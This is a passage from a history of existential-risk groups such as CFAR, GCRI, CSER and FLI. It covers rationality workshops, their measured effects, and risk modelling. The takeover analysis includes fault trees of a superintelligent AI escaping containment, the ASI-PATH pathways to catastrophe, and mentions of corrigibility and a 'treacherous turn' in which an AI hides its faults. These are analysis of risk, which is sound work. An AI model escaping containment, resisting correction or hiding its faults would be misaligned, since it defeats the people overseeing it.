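Julia Galef, another of the centre's founders, argued for the second and third steps in a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarises her as saying that people rely on quick mental shortcuts that often fail in modern conditions, and that training clever people to decide well is crucial to a better future. In 2015 CFAR added that better thinkers would improve the world's chances "regardless of what the important problems turn out to be".

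The third step is the most doubtful. In a discussion under one of CFAR's posts, a reader retold a story about Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who discovered the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgement, which its members expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them realised that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took another eight years. If Kahneman could not avoid the error, a few days of classes might not help much. Another reader replied that knowing about an error might make people less prone to it without making them immune. That is fair, but somebody would then have to measure the improvement.

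The fourth step combines teaching people to reason better with finding recruits, and these aims can conflict. Some people who learn to judge arguments better will conclude that AI risk is not the most important problem. A training centre that hopes for recruits has a reason to pay more attention to the people who agree with it.

### A workshop, and three of its techniques

Between 2012 and 2020 the centre ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer. A place cost $3,900, CFAR recalled when it restarted in 2025. Around 25 participants stayed in a large house with the instructors and volunteers, usually in shared bedrooms. They wrote a "bugs list" of things in their lives they wanted to fix, then took small classes and practised each technique in pairs on their own problems. Conversations continued over meals and late into the evening. Leah, an instructor for a year, used to tell people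 she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Participants learned to use slow, deliberate reasoning more often, and to treat their quick intuitions as information instead of ignoring them.

One technique, "Murphyjitsu", uses those intuitions to plan for failure. It is named after Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. Suppose a student wants to send her supervisor a research proposal by 1 March.

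1. She states the plan in concrete terms, including the date.
2. She imagines that it is 2 March and she has not sent the proposal, and notices how surprised she feels.
3. If she isn't very surprised, she asks herself what went wrong. Perhaps she kept putting off the writing until she had read one more paper.
4. She changes the plan to prevent this, for example by promising her supervisor a rough draft in February.
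5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 until failure would come as a shock.

People who ask whether a plan will work tend to picture it working, and they often find it easier to explain a failure if they imagine it has already happened. But the technique is only as good as the person's intuitions. A student who has missed deadlines before has a fair idea of how it happens. Nobody has experience of losing control of a superintelligence, so the technique should help people run an AI safety project more than it helps them foresee how AI might go wrong.

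The student may still forget what she intended to do, so she also needs a "trigger-action plan". She picks a specific event that will certainly happen and ties a small action to it: "When I sit down with my morning coffee, I will open the proposal before my email." She then mentally rehearses the sequence a few times. Psychologists had studied such plans since the 1990s under the name "implementation intentions".

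"Double crux" is a technique for disagreements. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a student should go into AI safety research this year.

1. They agree on exactly what they disagree about.
2. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. The first friend thinks the student should go because research done now will still be useful when AI is more advanced. The second thinks the student should not, because that research will soon be obsolete.
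3. They compare their cruxes. Here they have found the same one from opposite sides.
4. They stop arguing about the student and look for evidence on the crux, such as how much ten-year-old safety research people still use.

The first friend would give up the main claim if the crux were false, and the second would accept it if the crux were true, so once they agree about the crux, they will agree about the main claim. Amodei and Yudkowsky came close to finding a shared crux in their 2013 argument over MIRI's strategy, when both thought that a lot depended on how well people would be able to see an AI system's inner workings. Neither could prove his view at the time, so finding a crux doesn't always end a disagreement.

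### What the centre's own studies found

For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Before their workshop, 196 people filled in a questionnaire, and 135 of them (69%) filled in another about a year later. Their average age was 27. The study had no comparison group.

Keys reported each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move a typical participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

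| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Score on a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
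| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases and self-improvement | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. If nothing had changed, about one would have reached significance by chance, so chance alone does not explain the results.

But the study found no improvement in reasoning itself. In the puzzle in the table, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got this right, compared with 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be luck. Keys also tested three common biases. To stop people from remembering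 the questions, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left too few answers to detect the biases at all, so the study cannot show whether the workshop reduced them.

Keys acknowledged other weaknesses. People may have told the centre what they thought it wanted to hear. On the survey's questions about projects, the biggest gain (0.48) was in thinking ahead about obstacles, which the workshop teaches people to see as good. The 61 people who never answered the second survey may also have benefited less. If they did not change at all, every effect would shrink to 69% of its size, and the largest in the table would fall from 0.45 to 0.31.

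The missing comparison group is a bigger problem, because people may have been improving anyway. Keys pointed out that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year in people of this age, far less than 0.24. The gap between the two surveys also varied from about six months to a year and a half, and people with longer gaps had not improved more. This is good evidence against slow, steady growth, but it doesn't rule out that people signed up at a low point and would have recovered within six months. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, and on average they leaned very slightly towards a high one, but all stressed that they were guessing.

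A small randomised trial in 2012 had dealt with this problem by admitting applicants at random. It found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. The 2015 study found both gains again, though Keys warned that the 2012 trial had few participants and many measures, which makes false positives more likely. He did not repeat it on a larger scale because he would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

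The workshops probably helped many people feel and work somewhat better, a decent result for four days. But the case for reducing existential risk this way required people to judge hard questions better, and the study had not focused on the accuracy of participants' beliefs or their effect on the world.

### AI safety becomes the stated aim

Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (3 December 2016) that the centre would concentrate on people working on existential risk, especially from AI. She thought poor collective thinking was holding the field back more than a shortage of supporters. The centre would look for AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people fascinated by how thinking works.

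Salamon promised not to push the centre's own opinions about AI. Making AI safe was a research problem, she wrote, and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." She called this approach "Brier-boosting" after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's forecasts are. A forecast that gives an event probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't.

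Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong member, objected that nobody should want to boost a Brier score, because lower scores are better. His more serious complaint was that the score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their scores are 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecaster was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, −ln *p*, gives them 4.6 and 13.8. This makes the Brier score a poor guide for people who study unlikely catastrophes.

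Most critics were more worried about neutrality. One, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a 2011 minicamp, argued that if the staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who cared about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that made AI look important. The lawyer added that they would miss what other kinds of people could teach them, and that progress on AI risk is so hard to see that nobody could easily tell whether the methods worked. A participant in a workshop that May commented on CFAR's announcement that they had been willing to attend partly because the centre seemed separate from MIRI, even though the two shared staff and office space. Some donors said they would stop giving.

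Salamon replied in a second post that the centre was too small to serve every cause equally, but could still treat its students fairly. She said it would give them all the information they would want, even if that might lead them to what the staff considered the wrong conclusion. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers with different views and avoid any method that would work less well if students understood it. Some readers supported the change because people who cared about AI could cooperate more easily once everyone knew the centre's purpose.

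Her rules were good, but students had no way to check whether the staff followed them. The best argument for the announcement is that the centre had never been as neutral as it looked. Salamon admitted that she had mishandled this with Galef and Michael Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation without a favoured cause. In 2025 she added that most of the centre's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because the centre recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. The pressure the lawyer feared therefore existed long before 2016, and the announcement at least let participants take it into account.

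In 2016 Salamon was still looking for words to describe the aim. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) records one attempt, "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". By 2019 CFAR was running workshops for computer scientists, who needed no prior knowledge of AI risk, and was using some of the new material in its general workshops. So the focus on AI influenced what everyone learned, as the lawyer had predicted, though not necessarily for the worse.

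Defenders of the centre often mention Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who attended workshops before they helped found the Future of Life Institute. The workshops may have helped them find collaborators, but can't explain why Tallinn cared about AI, because he was already supporting the Singularity Institute in 2011. The same 2011 alumnus had once looked forward to rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, but five years later was very disappointed. The alumnus now thought rationality training could make awkward young engineers 10% to 20% more productive and improve their social lives.

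### Second thoughts and a second start

In 2020 Salamon had what she calls something of an existential crisis about the centre, and the centre stopped running regular workshops. It ran four workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022 but otherwise did little in public until 2025.

In the 2025 appeal, she criticises the old workshops much as opponents had in 2016. She had been constantly frightened about AI. She was most interested in guests who might work on AI safety, give money or spread the community's ideas, and was too tired to care much about other talents. She thinks the staff claimed more authority than they deserved and too often tried to do something to their guests without listening to them. She had also sometimes withheld information about how the centre worked so that outsiders could not criticise its plans.

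A former employee who worked there for three years, until 2019, responded to the plan to restart by warning friends and family to stay away, saying that some staff had hidden agendas and did not reliably put participants' interests first. The former employee thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants. The centre counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, some by repeat participants, so even a few per cent would be dozens of cases. But the former employee gave no details, and another reader complained that the charge was too vague to answer or fix. The centre now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, because there is some evidence that intense workshops like its own can set off an episode.

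According to CFAR, the centre tried out new classes at a summer camp in June 2025 and held its first full workshop in three years that November. About two-thirds of the material is old, including the three techniques described above, and the rest encourages people to trust their own judgement about what works for them. In the most popular session, which lasted three and a half hours, participants took turns as a "hero", who worked on any problem they liked for about ten minutes, and a "sidekick", who helped as the hero directed. Similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked. Salamon, who helped to run the workshop, took the friendlier mood as a sign that the old problem was solved, though a single workshop is weak evidence for that.

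All the instructors now work part-time, and a place costs $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. A second workshop followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR scheduled a third in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. The centre received $316,000 in two large gifts in 2025, but its year-end appeal fell short of its goal, according to CFAR's page on the funding site Manifund. Salamon no longer asks people to attend or donate on the grounds that it will help with AI risk, and she says she would rather close the centre than do so again.

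## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and quantitative risk analysis

While the Center for Applied Rationality tried to improve people's judgement, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett thought the study of global catastrophe mainly needed better methods, which professional risk analysts already had. The idea for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute came up when they talked at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, according to the institute's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. They founded the institute the next year.

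Baum (2015) explained in answers on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had seen no institute able to work rigorously across all the risks. He considered the Future of Humanity Institute more philosophical than his group, and MIRI did technical AI research, which his group did not. The new institute mostly attracted social scientists, policy researchers and people who build numerical models of risk.

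### One study for every risk

Baum would not say which risk worried him most, partly because the risks affect one another. For example, if countries were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the planet would warm quickly just when the survivors were least able to cope. A remedy can also create a new danger. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but a programme to build them could make war more likely. AI belongs in the same study because it could affect other risks, for example if armed forces used it to help control nuclear weapons.

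Baum also thought people should rank the actions they could take, not the risks. For example, an astronomer may do more good by working on asteroids, a small risk, than by working badly on a larger one.

By 2015 the institute's main project was an "integrated assessment", which would study all the risks together and look for the best ways to reduce them. Baum said that up to about $1 million a year would suit the institute well, but that it had much less. He was its only full-time employee, and it had no office. Most large funders ran separate programmes for each risk, so he pieced the assessment together from other projects, such as a synthetic biology study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. He said the institute's biggest mistake had been to take on an unfocused mix of projects, but this would have been hard to avoid with funding divided by risk.

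### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the event people want to prevent and works backwards to its causes. Engineers have long used such trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Two kinds of "gate" connect the causes:

- At an AND gate, the event above happens only if every event below it happens. If those events are independent, one multiplies their probabilities.
- At an OR gate, the event above happens if at least one event below it happens. If they are independent, one multiplies the chances that each does not happen and subtracts the result from 1.

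Suppose a laboratory builds a very powerful AI. It will cause a catastrophe only if it has harmful goals and containment fails. Containment fails if the developers never install any, or if the AI is able to escape it. With invented numbers, the calculation has two steps:

1. There is a 10% chance that the developers install no containment and a 20% chance that the AI is able to escape. The OR gate gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.
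2. There is a 30% chance that the AI has harmful goals. The AND gate gives 0.28 × 0.3 = 8.4%.

If nobody really knows how likely the AI is to be able to escape, the total could be much lower or higher:

| AI is able to escape | Containment fails | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 28% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 91% | 27.3% |

Making escape twenty times less likely, from 20% to 1%, reduces the total probability of catastrophe by only about 60%, because the developers may still install nothing. The same reduction in the probability of harmful goals would make a catastrophe twenty times less likely. Analysts look for what *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the disaster. Both of the minimal cut sets in this tree include harmful goals.

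The calculation also assumes that the causes are independent. Developers who install no containment may be careless about goals too. If the chance of harmful goals is 60% for them and stays at 30% for everyone else, the total rises from 8.4% to 11.4%.

### The pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, which a journal published in 2017, drew a much larger tree of this kind and named it ASI-PATH. A grant from the Future of Life Institute partly paid for the work, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser were among those who commented on a draft. The model covers one family of scenarios, in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

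1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a "seed AI" that is able to start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

If each condition has a 50% chance, given that the others hold, the chance of catastrophe is under 2%, but it rises to 53% if each has a 90% chance. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's scenario had too many parts. A tree at least lets critics identify the part they doubt.

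Several of the conditions have their own branches. People might build a seed AI through whole brain emulation, or they might invent a new design, such as an AGI, a program that imitates parts of the brain, or a system that is poor at most things but very good at AI research. Large neural networks trained on human writing have no separate branch, though they fit under AGI.

The containment branch covers attempts to stop the AI from becoming superintelligent and attempts to restrain it afterwards. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the first *or* the second fails, but in the next sentence they say that the AI must both become superintelligent *and* escape restraint. The second version must be right, since people are safe if either defence works. An OR gate would greatly overstate the risk. The slip is easy to find because Barrett and Baum set out the model's logic step by step,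 which is a good reason to draw such trees even without numbers.

The model includes the two main proposals of the time for giving an AI safe goals. MIRI wanted proofs before anyone switched the AI on, while others, including Ben Goertzel, wanted to train it with reward and punishment as it grew. A third branch covers any other approach. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 ways to fail.

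Barrett and Baum did not know whether precautions at the design stage would be enough, or whether people would also need to take precautions while the AI improved itself. They therefore drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each set of precautions independently has a 40% chance of failing. If either set is enough, the AI's goals are unsafe only when both fail, which has a 16% chance. If both are necessary, the chance of unsafe goals is 64%. Someone who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should use 40%, but would learn more by finding out which is true.

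Barrett and Baum meant the tree to help people choose precautions as well as understand the danger. They attached five precautions to it: boards that review risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of one AI to restrain another. The effect of each can vary from branch to branch. A review board might easily notice a large project to imitate the brain but miss an AI that emerges from networks already in use. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI that improves slowly, but not with one that improves very fast.

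### Whether the numbers mean anything

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for any of this. They considered many of the inputs highly uncertain and thought that estimating them properly would take much more research.

In the next paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did put some numbers into the model, using it to study a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. The two disagreed about whether people can tell what an AI values, whether people can give it good values, and whether it might develop good values by itself. Baum and colleagues found that the estimated risk could change greatly depending on whose judgement they used. They also found that how tightly people should confine an AI depends on the balance between the first two questions. This makes sense because confinement is more useful if people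 can use the time to find out whether the AI's values are good.

One objection is that a tree turns guesses into a figure like 8.4%, which looks like a measurement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in other ways. The institute had met the same problem with a much better documented risk, when Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack. According to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), their estimates of the yearly chance of war ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how likely people are to act on a false alarm.

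A tree can also leave out the path that events actually take. Barrett and Baum included branches labelled "other" for this reason, but nobody knows what probability to give them. If the known paths add up to 1% and the unknown ones could be anything from 0% to 5%, the total is between 1% and 6%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the paths nobody has analysed. The model also leaves out every AI catastrophe that doesn't involve a self-improving system taking over.

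Barrett and Baum replied that uncertainty "only means that quantification should proceed carefully, not that it should not proceed". Bostrom had made a related point, quoted by Open Philanthropy, that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. People who decide what to fund already act on some view of the probabilities, and to draw a tree they have to state that view. This is a good reason to draw the tree, but a weaker reason to trust the total probability calculated from it. Comparisons between precautions are safer to rely on, because some of these comparisons hold for a wide range of inputs. Even so, they have been slow to influence decisions. A decade after ASI-PATH, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still difficult to use for choosing precautions or setting limits on acceptable risk.

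### Counting the AGI projects

In 2017, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told its supporters that research on the dangers of AGI had been "largely disconnected" from what AGI developers were doing. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active AGI project and record, among other things, its location, its stated goals, any military connections and any work on safety. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

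*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with more sources and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from better searching. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute now counted 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed at least 25. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had ended and 15 new projects had started.

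The 2020 projects fell into three main groups. Some companies said they wanted to benefit humanity and were active on safety. Academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge, and small private companies had various goals, but neither group was active on safety. Few companies listed profit as a goal, though the survey warned that they might still put it ahead of safety. It found no large government projects and suggested that governments might therefore matter mainly as regulators.

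That was a useful picture of AGI development two years before ChatGPT. But the surveys relied on what projects published about themselves, and a count gives a tiny project the same weight as one with over 100 times the staff. The activities of the few largest projects matter more for judging risk.

### Measures that people want anyway

Baum thought research was worth little unless somebody used it. He was proudest of the institute's contact with people who work on nuclear weapons, including diplomats at the United Nations. He advised anyone worried about AI to meet AI researchers and funders and listen to what they were willing to do.

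Such people often have little interest in arguments about the far future, so Baum looked for measures they would accept for other reasons. Grain stores that help in a drought would also feed people after a nuclear war, and governments find them easier to justify as protection against drought. In New York, Baum supported a zoning change that the city presented as a way to get more affordable housing, because he expected it to reduce greenhouse gas emissions too. He also took up a colleague's suggestion to "piggyback" on space programmes, which governments pay for anyway.

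This approach avoids the moral disputes that Bostrom's argument leads to, and it can succeed even if nobody is persuaded about extinction. It works less well where ordinary benefits also favour actions that increase the risk. A company has commercial reasons to make its AI reliable, but also to make it more powerful.

### A very small institute turns to politics

The institute never grew much, peaking at five core staff in 2021 and 2022. When Barrett left for a post at the Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, Baum was the only one remaining. In the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he wrote that funders and colleagues preferred work on single risks, but he took full responsibility for its small size. He had considered closing the institute but kept it open because he still saw a need for an independent group that studies all the risks, since work on one can make another worse.

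In 2024 Baum also published a paper on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take over the world. He assessed them in seven ways and found that they fell short in all seven, but recommended checking future models against the same list. The next year he attributed his scepticism to the theory that such models are "bags of heuristics", collections of rules of thumb without deeper understanding. This now looks like a weak reason for comfort, because a system may not need deep understanding to do great harm. By July 2026 he still thought an imminent takeover unlikely but called the uncertainty worrying (Baum 2026).

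Baum's latest research is mostly about politics. Since April 2025 he has published a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk, in which he criticises his own profession. Risk analysts usually give neutral advice directly to officials. Baum now thinks this excludes ordinary citizens and leaves nobody organised to push back when officials get things wrong. He wants experts to help citizens campaign, and cites the 1980s movement for nuclear arms control, which he believes helped to end the Cold War. That is hard to prove, since many other factors contributed to its end.

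The institute still works on a range of risks. In August 2026 Baum and four colleagues published a report on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk, including through research, pollution and disaster relief. Baum welcomes the growing public opposition to AI data centres, which he says is changing policy. But he thinks the public can campaign for the wrong thing, citing opposition to nuclear power, which he believes comes from misjudging the risks of different energy sources.

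## Two groups that recruited established scientists, in Cambridge and Boston

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had careful methods but few well-known supporters. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had supported the Singularity Institute, helped start two groups that had well-known supporters before they had any staff. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) launched publicly at the University of Cambridge in November 2012, and the Future of Life Institute opened in the Boston area in 2014. Their founders expected people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or had dismissed him, to listen to scientists they already respected.

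### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn to a conference dinner in Copenhagen and asked him what he did these days. Tallinn answered that he tried to persuade people to take the dangers of AI seriously. In his gloomier moments, he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he had known of the idea but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone a successful software engineer.

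Price was about to become Cambridge's Bertrand Russell professor of philosophy, a chair named after the man who helped start the Pugwash Conferences. He already knew the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who had published a book on catastrophic risks in 2003 and worried most about biotechnology. Price brought Rees and Tallinn together when Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture, and the three agreed to found a centre, as Hebden reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015).

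Price had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism. His own argument was more modest:

1. Human intelligence evolved under tight limits. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and run on very little energy.
2. That intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it explains why people control their surroundings better than other animals do.
3. Machines do not have the same limits, so they may one day do what brains do, only much faster and better.

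People would then lose the advantage that has kept them in charge. Price expected readers to doubt the third step. Some would say that a machine can never write philosophy or appreciate beauty, but he replied that it may not need to do either to control the environment better than people can. Others would say that AI will stall at some level. He asked them to name the level, perhaps that of a fish or an early mammal, and say what biology did next that no machine could do.

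These are good replies to anyone who thinks such machines are impossible, but they do not show when the machines will arrive or that the machines will do harm. Price concluded only that there was cause for concern, which is about as much as the argument supports.

### Headlines first, researchers later

When the University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012, Price said he hoped it would give these questions "academic respectability". Many journalists focused on robots, although the founders also planned to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. The Associated Press story, Hui's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), opened with the question of whether computers could take over the world. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture from the *Terminator* films.

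At the time, the centre consisted of a website and a growing list of advisers, which came to include the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that the founders had chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

The names did not bring in money by themselves. All three founders had other commitments, so Price asked the Future of Humanity Institute for help. In January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the Oxford institute, agreed to run the new centre part-time later that year, with a donation from Tallinn to cover the costs. He hoped to hire a research team in the spring of 2014 if the application succeeded. The centre did not advertise its first research posts until March 2015, and he left Oxford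 to work for it full-time that April. He told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

The first new researcher, Shahar Avin, arrived in September 2015, almost three years after the headlines. A year later there were eight, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). He explained that the first grants had gone largely to philosophy and social science, partly because of who the founders were. Most of the grants could not pay for administrators, whom the centre badly needed, and the centre's overall funding was due to end in September 2018. The centre's reputation helped it win academic grants, but it had to work within their conditions, as the Future of Humanity Institute had done in its early years.

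### Beyond AI

Price's essay defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to humanity that are "our fault". The definition leaves out asteroids and volcanoes, which the founders considered smaller and better understood risks, but covers far more than AI. Under Rees's influence, the centre soon also took an interest in engineered organisms and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

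A debate that the centre hosted in March 2015 shows the sort of question it wanted scientists to face. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. One way to get that figure is to suppose a 1-in-500,000 chance of an escape that kills a billion people:

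1,000,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2,000.

Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had worked on the original study, replied that the research shows which mutations to watch for and whether vaccines would still work. Governments could then judge whether to spend millions preparing for a pandemic that might arise naturally.

Lipsitch thought the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year were a thousand times too high. But research that made a natural pandemic even slightly less deadly would save far more than two people a year. So at two deaths a year, he is right only if the experiments have almost no benefit, and Smith had given reasons to think they have some. If Lipsitch's original estimate is correct, Smith would also have needed to estimate the benefit.

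In 2016 the centre's researchers worked on biotechnology governance, disaster law, the ethics of future generations and the early detection of new dangers, and an ecologist was about to join them to study environmental catastrophe. The philosopher Yang Liu worked on decision theory for advanced AI and hoped to connect MIRI's research with academic work on the subject. Avin led a group that classified catastrophes by their effects rather than their causes. The group asked which system people depend on would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people might not prevent it. A volcanic eruption, a nuclear war and a crop disease could all ruin the food supply, for example, so the same precautions might help against each.

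Beard and Torres describe this interest in connected systems as a third wave in the study of existential risk, after the transhumanists and the effective altruists. SJ Beard joined the Cambridge centre in 2016, so this is partly an insider's account. The approach addresses Carla Cremer's complaint that the Oxford institute treated each danger separately. But a scheme built around food, water and power fits superintelligence rather badly, because a hostile AI could choose which system to attack.

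In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence to study the near-term and long-term effects of AI. Price became its director. The proposal came out of the existential risk centre and the humanities institute that housed it, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), but the new centre was independent and had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. At the opening in October 2016, Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

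This was probably the Cambridge group's largest early success, and fame clearly helped. Cambridge attracted money on this scale by offering to study a technology's opportunities as well as its dangers.

### A hub on the East Coast

The Future of Life Institute had five founders: Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the California cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, who was then at Harvard, and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. It had links to the rationalist community through Tegmark and Tallinn, who had attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality. The institute also thanked Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser of MIRI, and Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, for their help with its list of research questions for AI.

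In her early slides *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, Krakovna reviewed the research of the Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley groups and of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and asked where a new group would fit. She proposed a hub on the East Coast of the United States that would draw on Harvard and MIT, and whose work would include advocacy and conferences as well as research.

The launch at MIT in May 2014 followed this plan. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel that included Tallinn, Church and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. In their mission statement, which CSER reproduced, the founders wrote of "optimistic visions of the future" as well as safeguarding life. The institute ran entirely on volunteers for more than a year, so unlike Cambridge, it could organise events without waiting for grants.

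### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Cambridge centre helped to organise the conference on the future of AI, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes the guests as leading builders of AI from universities and companies, together with experts in economics, law and ethics. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Before then, people who built AI had seldom spent several days talking with those who feared it.

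Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference led many prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety to take it more seriously. It also convinced Karnofsky that AI researchers had no strong hidden counterarguments. The main results were an open letter, a document on research priorities and, within two weeks, a promise of $10 million from Musk.

More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Hawking and many AI researchers. They called for "expanded research" to make sure that "increasingly capable" AI systems are "robust and beneficial", without mentioning extinction. Every part of that request made the letter easy to sign. "Expanded research" would mean more money for academics and would not require anyone to slow down. "Increasingly capable" covers a slightly better self-driving car as well as a superintelligence. A "robust" system does what its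 makers want, which every engineer already favours, and "beneficial" leaves open who benefits and how.

A signature was therefore weak evidence of what someone believed about existential risk. The letter was meant to let researchers work on AI safety without seeming to endorse Yudkowsky's forecasts, and its vague wording suited that purpose well.

The research priorities did something cleverer. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an expanded version for people who might apply for grants, sorts the technical problems under four headings. Consider a robot that moves goods around a warehouse:

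- Verification asks, "Did I build the system right?" The engineers required the robot to slow down near people, and they want proof that it always will.
- Validity asks, "Did I build the right system?" The robot follows every rule but blocks a fire exit, because nobody thought to write a rule about exits.
- Security is about stopping outsiders from taking over the robot.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the robot if they built it wrong.

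The survey uses the same four headings for the long term. Validity now includes how to keep an AI's goals stable. Security includes how to contain an AI through software, hardware and psychological means, the last of which recalls Yudkowsky's games with the gatekeepers. Control includes "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. MIRI had worked on several of these problems for years with few academic readers, and here they appear as harder versions of questions engineers already asked.

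The comparison is limited because a warehouse robot does not try to hide its faults, whereas an AI preparing Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would. Someone could do excellent work on the near-term problems and make no progress on that danger. The survey also discusses mathematical proofs of correct behaviour at length, but says such guarantees were very hard to get for systems that learn, the kind companies went on to build.

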